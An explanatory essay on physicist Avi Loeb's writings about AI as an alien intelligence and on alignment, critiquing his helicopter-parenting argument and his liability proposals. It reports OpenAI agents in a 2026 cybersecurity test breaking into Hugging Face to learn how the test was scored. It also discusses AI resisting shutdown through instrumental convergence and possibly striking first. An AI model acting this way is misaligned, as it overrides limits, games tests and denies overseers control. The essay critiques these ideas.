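# Avi Loeb on AI risk and AI as an alien intelligence

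## Who Avi Loeb is and what the essays are

Avi Loeb is an Israeli-American theoretical physicist at Harvard University. He made his name in cosmology and later became one of the most visible scientists arguing that alien technology may have passed through the solar system. Between 2021 and April 2026 he also published more than forty short essays with "AI" in the title. In them he mainly argues that AI is a kind of alien mind, that people will do better to persuade it than to dominate it, and that machines, not living bodies, will travel between the stars. Most readers of these essays already know Loeb for his claims about alien technology, and many have already judged him by those claims.

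### Career and public roles

Loeb's standing in cosmology is largely undisputed. He finished a PhD in physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem at 24, spent five years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and then moved to Harvard. According to the biography on Harvard's *Professor Avi Loeb*, he has written eight books and over a thousand papers, on subjects including black holes, the first stars and the future of the universe. His h-index is 135, meaning that 135 of those papers have each been cited at least 135 times. He chaired Harvard's astronomy department from 2011 to 2020, longer than anyone else. He sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2019 and 2020, and for nine years he chaired the advisory committee of Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny probes to nearby stars.

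In July 2021 Loeb launched the Galileo Project, funded by donations, to look for extraterrestrial technology on and near Earth. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has traditionally listened for radio signals instead. Both respond to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has observed another civilization even though the galaxy is old and large. If civilizations send out hardware instead of messages, or die and leave hardware behind, a radio telescope could miss them all.

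The project has set up observatories to record objects crossing the sky, and in June 2023 Loeb went to the Pacific to drag the seabed for fragments of a meteor that he believes came from outside the solar system. *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*, a running index of his commentaries, lists diary reports from that expedition numbered up to 43. The index shows that by January 2024 he was denying that the droplets he recovered were coal ash.

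Loeb's newest post is chair of the UAP Science Advisory Council, which he announced on June 13, 2026, as MeriTalk reported. UAP stands for unidentified anomalous phenomena, the US government's current term for UFOs. The council is an outside body that advises an interagency board under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Space Daily's *The Harvard astrophysicist best known for arguing that ʻOumuamua might have been* (2026), though headlines usually place it in the White House. Kovac's *The White House goes all in on aliens with new UAP Science* (2026) reports that it has no budget beyond some travel costs and no access to classified material. Its members include Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who told Kovac that none of the exotic explanations will pan out, and Timothy Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral who claims that the United States has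 recovered crashed craft. In September 2026 the council met privately at the intelligence director's office, according to David's *The US government is 'sincere in its efforts to understand UAP'* (2026).

Loeb told DefenseScoop (*New science advisory council forms to help US government resolve the UAP*, 2026) that about 40% of the reported phenomena have no reasonable explanation. That figure is easy to over-interpret, because a video without the camera's details, the distance or the viewing angle can stay unexplained forever, whatever it shows. The Pentagon has released nearly 300 files, and none confirms extraterrestrial life. Loeb says he starts by assuming that people made the objects.

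Some of his colleagues think the appointment ruins the whole effort. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist at Arizona State University, complained in the Associated Press's *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked to lead new White* (2026) that Loeb uses flawed methods to reach wild conclusions and shuns the more established science of looking for life beyond Earth. Others object that he often takes claims to the public before peer review. Most of this hostility goes back to two objects.

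### The dispute over ʻOumuamua and 3I/ATLAS

An interstellar object is a body that entered the solar system from outside it. Astronomers recognize one by its speed, because it moves too fast for the Sun's gravity to keep it in the solar system. They found the first, 1I/ʻOumuamua, in 2017, and the third, 3I/ATLAS, in July 2025.

ʻOumuamua was odd in several ways. Its brightness changed sharply as it rotated, and it had no visible tail or coma, the cloud of gas and dust that surrounds an active comet. It also had a slight acceleration away from the Sun that gravity could not explain. Comets do this too, because gas escaping from their heated side pushes them the other way, but nobody detected any gas coming from ʻOumuamua.

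In 2018, Loeb and a colleague, Shmuel Bialy, asked whether sunlight could have pushed the object. Light exerts a faint pressure. A larger area catches more of it, but a greater mass is harder to accelerate, so sunlight could explain the push only if the object was extremely thin. It is not obvious that any natural process makes large, thin sheets, though engineers might. The paper raised the possibility that the object was a light sail, a sheet that travels by catching sunlight, as one interpretation.

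The step from "thin" to "built" is the weak one, because it holds only if every natural explanation fails, and researchers have kept proposing new ones. In one of them, which Space Daily summarizes, cosmic rays slowly produce hydrogen inside an icy body, and the Sun's warmth then releases it. Hydrogen escaping without dust would push the object, but telescopes could not see the gas. Loeb rejected this model in March 2023, and researchers still argue over whether it or any other natural model fits all the observations. The object has gone, so no one can collect better data on it. Its acceleration remains unexplained, with several candidate causes, and there is no direct evidence that anyone manufactured it.

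3I/ATLAS is a stranger case to argue because it gives off plenty of gas, whereas ʻOumuamua was interesting for its apparent lack of it. The titles in Loeb's index show how his subject matter changed. In early August 2025 he stressed that the object had no visible tail and that there was no clear evidence of water around it. By August 24 he was writing about its carbon dioxide, and by November 8 about hydroxyl, a fragment that forms when sunlight breaks up water. Astronomers call an icy body that releases gas as it warms a comet. By November, a radio search had also found no transmission and had set an upper limit on how strong one could be.

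Loeb's case came to rest instead on a list of anomalies. Three that recur in the titles are these:

- The object's orbit lies within 5 degrees of the ecliptic, the plane in which Earth travels around the Sun. A craft sent to survey the planets might well choose such a path.
- It had a jet pointing towards the Sun, whereas a comet's tail normally points away.
- The gas around it contained nickel without iron, although the two metals usually occur together in nature.

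Each has a possible natural explanation. Ice vaporizing on the sunlit side of a comet throws dust toward the Sun. Sunlight soon pushes small grains back but has much less effect on large ones, and Loeb reported in December 2025 that 3I/ATLAS was shedding unusually large particles. Nickel can bind with carbon monoxide to form a compound that evaporates at far lower temperatures than the metal, so nickel could appear in the gas well before iron.

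If the object is natural, its orbit is a coincidence. If interstellar objects arrive from random directions, the chance that one travels within 5 degrees of Earth's orbital plane, in either direction around the Sun, is 1 − cos 5°, or only about 0.4%. But nobody had singled out the tilt before the object was found, and astronomers can measure many properties of a comet. If they measured 100 independent properties, each with a 0.4% chance of looking this odd, at least one would look this odd about a third of the time.

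Loeb's list had 12 anomalies by mid-November 2025, 15 by December 18 and 22 by the following March. This growth means little by itself, because we would expect some as more telescopes observed the object, whatever it was. Loeb knows this objection, and in the title of one December essay he asks whether anomalies that nobody predicted deserve any attention.

In *The scientific case for the existence of intelligent alien life*, Loeb responded to the comet experts by likening them to artificial intelligence systems that can only reflect the data they learned from. He has a point, because those experts studied comets from our own solar system, and an object from another star need not resemble them. But this also weakens Loeb's own argument, because it is hard to call an interstellar object abnormal if nobody yet knows what a normal one looks like. On the public evidence, a natural origin is much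 more likely for 3I/ATLAS, and probably for ʻOumuamua too.

This is a good reason to check Loeb's numbers and to notice when he treats something as possible in one paragraph and probable in the next. It doesn't settle whether his arguments about AI are right, because very few of them depend on either object being artificial.

### The essays on AI

Loeb's Debrief essay *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?*, written before 2025, is typical of these essays. In about 900 words, it starts with the power consumption of chatbots, discusses the Galileo Project and the best place in a planetary system to refuel a spacecraft, and ends with the bacteria in the human gut.

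In the refuelling passage, Loeb calculates how much energy a probe can collect from a star as it passes. Starlight weakens with the square of the distance from the star, while the time the probe spends in the neighborhood grows in proportion to that distance, so the energy it can collect is inversely proportional to the distance. Loeb concludes that a probe passing the Sun at Earth's distance can gather 100,000 times more energy than one at the midpoint between the Sun and the nearest star. That midpoint is roughly 134,000 times farther from the Sun than Earth is, so his figure is about right. A few paragraphs later, he observes that the brain has about as many neurons as the Milky Way has stars, which is roughly true but supports no conclusion. The essays mix calculations with comparisons like this one, and readers have to tell them apart themselves.

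Loeb publishes most of these pieces on Medium, a website where anyone can post. The Debrief, an online science and technology magazine, republishes many of them in a column called "Our Cosmic Neighborhood." Before the autumn of 2021 he wrote mainly for *Scientific American*. The material also includes interviews and transcripts of question-and-answer sessions. His index lists 33 titles for April 2026 alone. At that pace, the essays are closer to diary entries than to considered papers, and he returns to the same idea many times with small changes.

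Few of the essays are about AI. In 2025, nine essays mentioned AI in their titles, while more than a hundred mentioned 3I/ATLAS. The table counts every title in the index that contains "AI" or "artificial intelligence."

| Year | Titles naming AI | Themes that first appear in the titles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | AI astronauts; AI scientists |
| 2022 | 3 | Sentient AI; a link between UAP and AI |
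| 2023 | 7 | Creativity; alignment; legal liability |
| 2024 | 12 | AI as alien intelligence; avatars of the dead |
| 2025 | 9 | AI agents as scientists; effects on the human brain |
| 2026, to April 30 | 7 | AI agents in academic publishing; 3I/ATLAS as an AI |

These figures are rough and too low, because they exclude essays whose titles mention only ChatGPT, GPT-4 or LLMs, and essays that discuss AI but have titles about something else. For instance, the title of a July 2021 *Scientific American* piece did not mention AI, but Loeb ended it by hoping that "our AI systems will outsmart the aliens" in a galactic contest that he compared to a Wild West gunfight.

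Loeb's essays dealt first with space. The five titles from autumn 2021 concern machines that might replace astronauts, machines that might do science, and what other civilizations might send. He turned to sentience in June 2022 with *Could UAP Have Kinship to Our AI Systems?*, in which he speculated that some UAP might be extraterrestrial AI systems, drawn here because humans were about to build sentient ones. He followed it with a second essay on sentient AI in September.

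After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, the essays turned to AI on Earth. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. What the model learns is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Loeb calls these parameters connections and compares them to synapses, the junctions between brain cells. Much in the later essays depends on that comparison.

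Loeb published all seven of the 2023 essays with AI in their titles between February 22 and May 2. One is about whether AI can reproduce human creativity, and another is about whether future AI systems will be legally liable. A third, "AI Alignment Resembles Helicopter Parenting," is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values their makers intend. Loeb then went to sea to look for the meteor, and he didn't publish another essay with AI in its title until January 2024.

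Loeb returned to AI with another essay on liability and one on whether humans differ fundamentally from AI. In May 2024 he asked whether people would first encounter superhuman intelligence in extraterrestrials or in AI. On July 3 he published "Viewing AI as Alien Intelligence," the first title in which he stated outright the idea he is now best known for in this field. From that autumn he wrote more about his own profession, including what AI would do to the Nobel Prize and whether universities could keep up. In February 2025 he asked whether future Einsteins would be AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and a year later he asked whether such agents could fix academic publishing.

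Loeb kept writing about the older theme of sending AI to space in place of astronauts. He published "Will Autonomous AI Systems Replace Astronauts?" in September 2021 and "Lets Send AI Astronauts, Not Humans, to the Moon" on April 27, 2026, weeks after four people flew around the Moon on Artemis II.

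## Why Loeb calls AI an alien intelligence

Loeb calls a mind "alien" if it is built very differently from a human mind, wherever it comes from. By this definition, a chatbot from California can be as alien as a probe from another star. He makes two main arguments about what kind of mind an LLM is, and they are in tension. He argues that AI's hardware makes it unlike us, but also that enough connections would make it as unpredictable as we are.

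### The hardware argument

In The Debrief, Loeb concludes that AI is a kind of alien intelligence because it differs physically from the human brain. It runs on silicon rather than soft tissue and consumes gigawatts, compared with the brain's tens of watts. Its signals move at the speed of light, whereas a signal in the brain takes about half a millisecond to cross a synapse. Light would travel 150 kilometers in that time, a million times the size of a brain. Loeb also concludes that aligning AI with humans may in the long run be like putting "lipstick on a pig."

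Loeb's arithmetic is right. At 299,792 kilometers per second, light travels 149.9 kilometers in half a millisecond. A millionth of that is 15 centimeters, roughly the length of a brain. But Loeb is comparing a delay with a distance. Most of the half-millisecond is the time a nerve cell takes to release its chemical messenger, which corresponds to the time a computer circuit takes to switch. A cable corresponds to a nerve fiber. The fastest fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, or 5 centimeters in half a millisecond. Light in a data center's optical cables is about a third slower than in empty space, so it covers about 100 kilometers in the same time, which is still two million times as far as the nerve signal.

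That doesn't make it think two million times faster. To produce each word, an LLM has to run through all its layers in order and fetch billions of parameters from memory. Chatbots typically write tens of words a second, sometimes hundreds, while a person speaks two or three.

The comparison of power is less fair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put the largest operating AI data center at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). So a gigawatt is the power of an entire site, which can serve a great many people at once, while a brain uses about 20 watts and serves one. If a server with eight AI chips draws 10 kilowatts and answers a hundred people at the same time, each conversation takes 100 watts, five times what a brain uses. The true figure varies a lot with the model, but the ratio of 50 million that comes from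 dividing a gigawatt by 20 watts doesn't apply to a single conversation.

The real difference in energy use is in training. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. A one-gigawatt data center uses that much in 13 seconds, and training a leading model takes weeks or months.

Even if every number were fair, different hardware wouldn't imply a different mind. An LLM is a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the same parameters give practically the same answers on chips from different manufacturers. If someone built a chip that ran the model on 20 watts, the model's answers would not become any more human. The hardware determines how fast the model runs and what it costs to run, but the answers depend on the parameters, which come from training, mostly on human text.

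This is awkward for Loeb, who likened the comet experts to AI systems that can only reflect their training data. A system that only reflected human writing would be about as close to human as a nonhuman mind could get. In *Our Future May Be Better with AI-Scientists*, Loeb (2021) had expected AI scientists to analyze data without human prejudice and to recognize extraterrestrial AI systems as their "technological relatives." He imagined one noticing that ʻOumuamua resembled 2020 SO, a NASA rocket booster from 1966 that sunlight had also pushed off course. But a model that learned astronomy from astronomers' papers starts out reflecting their views on astronomy and on Loeb.

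A better case for the word "alien," which doesn't depend on hardware, is that an LLM acquires mostly human knowledge in a way no human does. It learns by predicting text, from more of it than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. It has no body or childhood, and thousands of copies can work at once. Its abilities are also oddly uneven, as Loeb points out.

### The size argument

Loeb also argues that complexity makes a system unpredictable, which makes it appear to have free will. In The Debrief's *Is AI Alignment Research Akin to “Helicopter Parenting”?*, from the spring of 2023, he said GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had about 100 trillion connections. He said this was within a factor of 6 of the number of synapses in the human brain, and that people should therefore treat GPT-4's successors with the respect they show one another.

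OpenAI never published that figure, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already denied it. It came from Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who told *Wired* in August 2021 that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* traces how the claim spread, and its author takes some of the blame. He repeated it as fact in a September 2021 article that drew about 100,000 views. Altman denied it soon afterwards at an online meetup, and the author published a correction in April 2022. Charts with the old number still spread after ChatGPT came out, and two of them drew a combined five million views. Futurism reported that Altman then called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview before GPT-4 was announced.

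Feldman's company, Cerebras, sold computers for brain-sized networks, so it had a commercial interest in promoting the comparison that Loeb later used. In the same month as the *Wired* article, Cerebras (2021) announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. The press release put the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses and described parameters as "synapse equivalents." Feldman told VentureBeat (2021) that the company's machines could support networks of 120 trillion parameters, about a hundred times larger than the largest at the time.

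The better estimates of GPT-4's size are much lower, though OpenAI has confirmed none of them. The news site Semafor reported one trillion parameters, according to The Decoder. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) gives 1.8 trillion, inferred from a slide shown by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Loeb's factor of 6 implies that the brain has about 600 trillion synapses. By these estimates, the brain has 330 to 600 times as many synapses as GPT-4 had parameters. With Cerebras's lower figure for the brain, it still has 55 to 100 times as many.

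The wrong number doesn't defeat the argument, because a bigger model might close the gap. The larger problem is that parameters and synapses work differently. A parameter is one number by which the network multiplies a signal, and it normally stays fixed once training ends. A synapse is a junction between cells whose strength can change within a fraction of a second or over years. It sometimes fails to pass a signal on, and its effect depends on timing, the surrounding chemistry and where it sits on the cell. Imitating one synapse well might take many parameters. But an LLM applies the same parameter to every word it processes, so one parameter may do the work of many synapses. The two totals can't be compared because nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

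The totals are also not a very good measure of intelligence. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Among LLMs, The Decoder notes that smaller models, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA, could keep up with larger ones because they had more training data or a more efficient design.

Loeb also infers unpredictability from size, and something like a mind from unpredictability. But a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, is unpredictable after a few seconds, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Loeb seems to know this. Science Times' *Harvard Professor Says We Might Encounter Superhuman Intelligence on Earth* (2024) reports his view that an intelligent system responds efficiently to its surroundings and avoids the mistakes of a random walk, a path where chance decides every step. That is a much better test, and it doesn't depend on unpredictability.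 For example, you can be quite sure that a good chess program will beat you, even though its next move may surprise you.

An LLM is also unpredictable in a different way from a person. Part of the variety in its answers comes from randomness that its developers deliberately add when the model picks each word. Without that randomness, anyone with a copy of the model can predict its answer almost perfectly by running the copy first, which nobody can do with a person.

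In the 2021 essay, Loeb had suggested another mark of free will. If people knew of an equation that forecast their future, he wrote, they would act differently and prove it wrong. But a three-line program can do this too, by reading a forecast of its own output and printing something else.

In the alignment essay, Loeb claims that complexity produces the *appearance* of free will, which is hard to dispute. According to Science Times, he also theorizes that free will and consciousness themselves emerge once a system is complex enough. Counting connections does not support this stronger claim.

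### Chomsky's objection and the next Copernican revolution

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same differences between LLMs and people. Loeb quotes his 2023 *New York Times* article at length in *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence?* (The Debrief, May 2024). Chomsky argued that programs like ChatGPT work so differently from human reasoning that they have "ineradicable defects." They take in hundreds of terabytes of data and extrapolate the most likely answer, whereas the human mind works with small amounts of information and tries to create explanations.

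Loeb replies to Chomsky that a system can make trivial mistakes on some tasks and be superhuman on others. He argues that once a network has more connections than the brain has synapses, it should be as unpredictable and fascinating as a human mind. He adds that people tend to play down what is unfamiliar, so they might be slow to recognize a superior intelligence. His best-known line in reply, a joke that many of his summer interns hallucinate as well, answers a different complaint, that LLMs make things up.

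Chomsky was right about data. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while recent LLMs learn from ten trillion or more, about 100,000 times as many. But a system that learns inefficiently might still find explanations, and the events of 2026 are strong evidence that it can. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture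 about prime numbers.

No one had written these proofs down before, so the machines could not have copied them. A proof is also about as far from a "brute correlation" as reasoning gets, because one false step invalidates it. Chomsky was writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, and developers have since trained models much more on problems with checkable answers. But by calling the defects "ineradicable", he predicted that attempts to fix them would fail, and in mathematics that prediction has proved wrong.

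So Loeb was right that a very different kind of system could do superhuman work. But the proofs don't confirm his theory about connections, because leading labs generally keep their models' sizes secret, and how the agents were trained and how many there were may have mattered more than size.

Loeb places this dispute within a longer history. Copernicus removed the Earth from the center of the universe. In a lecture in Toruń, Copernicus's birthplace, Loeb used the phrase "Next Copernican Revolution" for a future discovery that humans are not the universe's intellectual center either. In 2021 he expected this discovery to come from alien equipment, but by 2024 he thought AI might bring it about first.

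He supports this with cosmic history. The early universe contained no carbon or oxygen, which stars made later, and humans appeared in the last ten-thousandth of cosmic time, or the last ten seconds if the whole history lasted a day. That overstates the age of our own species, *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old, or two seconds on the same scale.

This is a good argument against assuming that we must be the most intelligent things in existence. It isn't evidence that anything more intelligent exists, because arriving late doesn't determine how we rank. It also can't answer Chomsky, whose reasons could be right or wrong whether or not they flattered him. The two revolutions also differ, because the Earth was moving around the Sun long before Copernicus, while people had to build the machines that might now surpass them. Loeb himself doesn't seem quite ready to accept being surpassed.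 In Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Actually a Form of ‘Alien Intelligence,’ Harvard Professor Claims*, he says that AI will show that "we are not the pinnacle of creation," but also that it will be essential for humans "to maintain superiority."

### Two forecasts from 2024

In the May 2024 essay, Loeb wrote that the prospects of encountering superhuman intelligence within a decade were good, through either AI or extraterrestrials. His timing varies. In a *Scientific American* essay, he described AI outsmarting people "decades from now." He also told a reporter in Athens that the coming decades could make our future completely different from our past, according to IBTimes UK's *Are Aliens Even Real?*.

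The ten-year version of Loeb's forecast has done well. If "superhuman" means better than the best people in one field, AI reached that level in mathematics in about two and a half years. Loeb had allowed for trivial mistakes elsewhere, so by his own standard the encounter has arguably happened. If it means better than the best people at everything, the encounter hasn't happened yet, and the forecast has until 2034. The forecast comes true as soon as the likelier of its two encounters happens, so progress in AI doesn't support the extraterrestrial half. Nobody has confirmed any sign of extraterrestrial intelligence.

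The second forecast was that AI's exponential growth would probably level off within a decade or two because the electricity would run out. Growth has slowed but not stopped. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The slowdown alone does not show that electricity was the cause.

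Loeb has a point over the longer run. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, power use grows about 1.8-fold a year. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a single one-gigawatt site growing at that rate would need all of it in 14 years. AI as a whole would reach that limit sooner. These two growth rates therefore can't both last through Loeb's two decades.

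A power shortage need not hold back AI's intelligence, however. Epoch AI also found, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, though it expects that pace to slow. Loeb's own hardware comparison shows how much room there is for machines to become more efficient. If a brain can do what it does on 20 watts, a shortage of gigawatts limits today's machines but not necessarily how intelligent a machine can become.

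### Loeb's own AI agent

Loeb has also tried AI on his own work. In *Life As-We-Do-Not-Know-It*, an essay his index dates to February 5, 2026, Loeb (2026) described how a science reporter alerted him to a new object in a NASA catalog. Seven years earlier, a student had needed a week to search the same catalog for something similar, and another month to draft the paper. This time he asked an AI agent, which finished the search in ten minutes and was ready to plot the results and write a draft.

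Other Harvard researchers report large time savings too, though smaller than Loeb's. In *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, Pattison describes a theoretical physicist who completed a paper with AI in two weeks. It would otherwise have taken him about four months, or a graduate student up to two years. The physicist worked eight or nine times faster with AI, compared with about a thousand times faster for Loeb's search, but the physicist's figure is for a finished paper rather than a search result.

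The difference matters in this case. The object was probably a fast meteor seen over New Zealand on January 30, because the day after the essay Loeb published another, in whose title he states that this meteor was not interstellar. On February 9 he announced two other candidates, which may have come from the same search. In *Two Robust Interstellar Meteor Candidates in the Post-2018 CNEOS Fireball Database*, Cloete and Loeb (2026) calculate that these meteors exceeded the Sun's escape speed by 5.2 and 3.2 kilometers per second. They take the typical error in the database's speeds to be 0.55 kilometers per second, and after allowing for other uncertainties they put the excesses at 8.7 and 5.5 standard deviations.

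Those odds assume that the typical error applies to these two meteors. If the sensors occasionally get a speed badly wrong, a search for the fastest meteors will pick out those mistakes. A later paper that Loeb co-wrote, *A High-Likelihood Polar Interstellar Meteor Candidate* (2026), warns that measurement errors can make a meteor look interstellar. NASA does not publish the uncertainty for each event, so an agent that can search the catalog in ten minutes cannot look it up there.

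## Loeb on AI risk, alignment and control

Loeb set out his main argument about the dangers of AI in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out. He compared alignment to helicopter parenting, in which anxious parents manage everything their children do. He accepts that misaligned AI might threaten humanity's existence, but he thinks that trying to dominate AI forever will fail and that people should try to win it over instead.

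### The parenting argument

As Loeb presents it in The Debrief, the argument has roughly five steps:

1. An intelligent system that is too complex for observers to predict easily appears to have free will.
2. GPT-4's successors will be about as complex as the human brain.
3. So people should treat them with the respect they show one another.
4. Human history shows that intelligent beings tend to rebel when others suppress their freedom.
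5. So dominating sentient AI is a "lost battle," and people should guide it as they guide each other, with rewards, penalties and legal responsibility.

Loeb wants alignment research to continue, and he accepts retraining and some way of dealing with "harmful outliers." But he rejects permanent obedience, reasoning that good parents teach their values, hope the values stick and then let go. He wants scholars in the humanities to design a legal and ethical framework that treats AI systems as "equal partners in human society."

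Retraining is a strange item on this list because it changes the model itself. Developers normally score an LLM's behavior, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. They call the score a reward, but the model doesn't have to want it. If a government similarly rewired a criminal's brain until he no longer wanted to steal, nobody would say it had persuaded him. A fine or a prison sentence leaves the mind alone and changes what is worth doing, so it only works on something with interests it can lose.

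The claim about rebellion has a similar problem, because all of Loeb's evidence comes from humans. People who rebel want things that their rulers deny them, such as food, safety, dignity or their families, and nobody had to teach them to want these. Children are born with the same drives, so parents can rely on a great deal that they never taught, but an AI system may have none of these drives.

Instrumental convergence is a better reason to expect AI to resist control. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, so a system that pursues a goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. But this doesn't support Loeb's remedy of setting AI free, because a system that resists control to pursue a bad goal would then be free to pursue it. LLMs have also learned from many stories about slaves and robots that revolt, and they might imitate those revolts. That is a reason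 to be careful about how we treat LLMs, though it depends on AI being like us.

In the most dramatic case of AI misbehavior so far, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. That doesn't look much like a revolt, and more freedom would have made the break-in easier.

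Letting a child go is also safer than letting an AI go. A grown child joins a world full of adults with roughly the same powers, who can stop the child from doing much harm. The philosopher and computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a case without that balance in a fable about humans aligned to ants, who are far less capable than they are. The humans have learned their duties well, and they feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater. But when the ants later start dying in large numbers without an obvious cause, the humans don't know whether to respond, and they carry on with their tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead casts humanity as the adolescent, about to receive power that it may not be mature enough to use.

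Loeb quotes a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that fits badly with Loeb's conclusion. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for us to step in, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Because penalties come after the act, they can deter only someone who foresees them, and only if the act would leave a society able to impose them.

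Loeb fears that hostility between humans and AI could be the Great Filter, whatever might stop civilizations before anyone else notices them. This would explain why we see no signs of other civilizations only if their machines died out too, because machines that destroyed their makers and survived could still be detected.

### When responsibility would pass to the machine

Loeb proposes that AI systems become legally responsible for their actions once they develop abilities beyond those their manufacturers provided. He compares this to children growing out of their parents' custody.

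It is hard to say when this would happen. An LLM's abilities emerge in training instead of being programmed one by one, and developers often discover them by testing the finished model. If an ability counts as "provided" only when someone designed it, LLMs passed Loeb's threshold years ago. But if everything a model learns in training counts as provided, a model whose parameters stay fixed may never pass it. The law avoids this difficulty with children by mostly using age rather than ability.

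The larger problem is who pays for the damage. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a billion-dollar accident from 3% to 1%. The expected damage would fall by $20 million, so a developer who is liable should buy the precaution. If the liability has passed to the AI, the developer saves $10 million by skipping it, and the victims of an accident get nothing because the AI has no money. Loeb's rule would also free the developer from liability just when the system became hardest to predict.

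Most legal writers want to keep people responsible for this reason. According to Drexel University's *Q+A* (2025), there is always a human in the background whom liability can push to reduce the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare people who use AI to employers, who are responsible for what their agents do on their behalf. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, discusses the old rule on wild animals, under which a farmer whose pet wolf kills the neighbor's chickens must pay, even if the wolf had always been tame. The rule covers unpredictable behavior without relying on a theory of the wolf's free will.

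Rane (2026) starts, like Loeb, from AI's unpredictability but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Rane proposes that the law presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, that people will wrongly see human qualities in it, and that its creators need incentives to test it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, goes further in the magazine Noema. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so the threat of a later lawsuit can't deter them. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe.

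Loeb's position has some support. Above the Law (2025) quotes an argument that some form of legal personhood could help victims who can't tell which company is at fault, for instance when different companies made the software and the hardware. The law already treats corporations as persons, but a fine hurts a corporation because it has assets and owners. An AI system would need assets or insurance too, and someone would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one model were one defendant or a thousand.

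LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes a way to get part of what Loeb wants without these problems. It would make AI agents "legal actors," which have duties without being persons. At present, no law applies to an AI, so telling it to follow the law gives it no duties to obey. If agents had legal duties, developers could train them to obey those duties and courts could decide whether they had, while people could still pay for the damage agents caused.

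So far, plaintiffs have sued companies. De Vynck reports in *Who takes responsibility for AI?* that lawsuits have piled up against them over chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to do harm. Tech Policy Press describes one against Character.AI and Google, which a Florida judge allowed to proceed despite free-speech objections. The plaintiffs argue that the software has design defects, as one would argue about a faulty car.

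### Two stronger relatives of Loeb's proposal

If penalties need something to take away, AI systems could be given something to lose. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in their work on AI rights, which Salib explains in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). They have in mind highly capable future AI agents whose goals may conflict with ours. Today such agents would be the property of their makers or owners, which Salib and Goldstein think makes catastrophe more likely. People could switch off or alter the AI at will, so it would have a reason to strike first, and people who knew this would have a reason to strike before it did. If AI systems had the right to own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could gain more from trade than from fighting.

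Trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only if it expects to gain more from trading than from attacking. Suppose it gains 10 units a year from trade, expects to trade indefinitely and discounts the future by 5% a year. Peace is then worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200 units, so it should keep trading if an attack would bring 100 units on average, but not if it would bring 300. As AI grows more powerful, an attack becomes more likely to succeed, and human work may have less to offer in trade. Trade is therefore least likely to prevent an attack by the most dangerous systems, although it might keep the peace for a while before AI becomes that powerful.

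Salib and Goldstein's proposal is still better than Loeb's. Loeb offers AI respect because it resembles us, and he asks it to follow society's objectives. Their proposal only requires AI to have goals that money and contracts can serve, so AI doesn't need to have free will or share any of our values.

The other related proposal takes the parenting metaphor more literally than Loeb does. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues argue that developers usually build a model's abilities first and add human values afterwards, which leaves the model easy to misalign. They propose changing the training data so that the model encounters values from the start. For instance, they would present information as lived experience, simulate social interactions and order the material deliberately, as a child encounters simple things before hard ones.

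Loeb is mostly concerned with what happens after an AI's childhood, when he thinks the parents should let go, whereas Aydin and colleagues focus on the childhood itself. Their plan would be useful even to someone who never intended to give the AI freedom. Testing it properly would be expensive, because developers would have to train a large model from the beginning.

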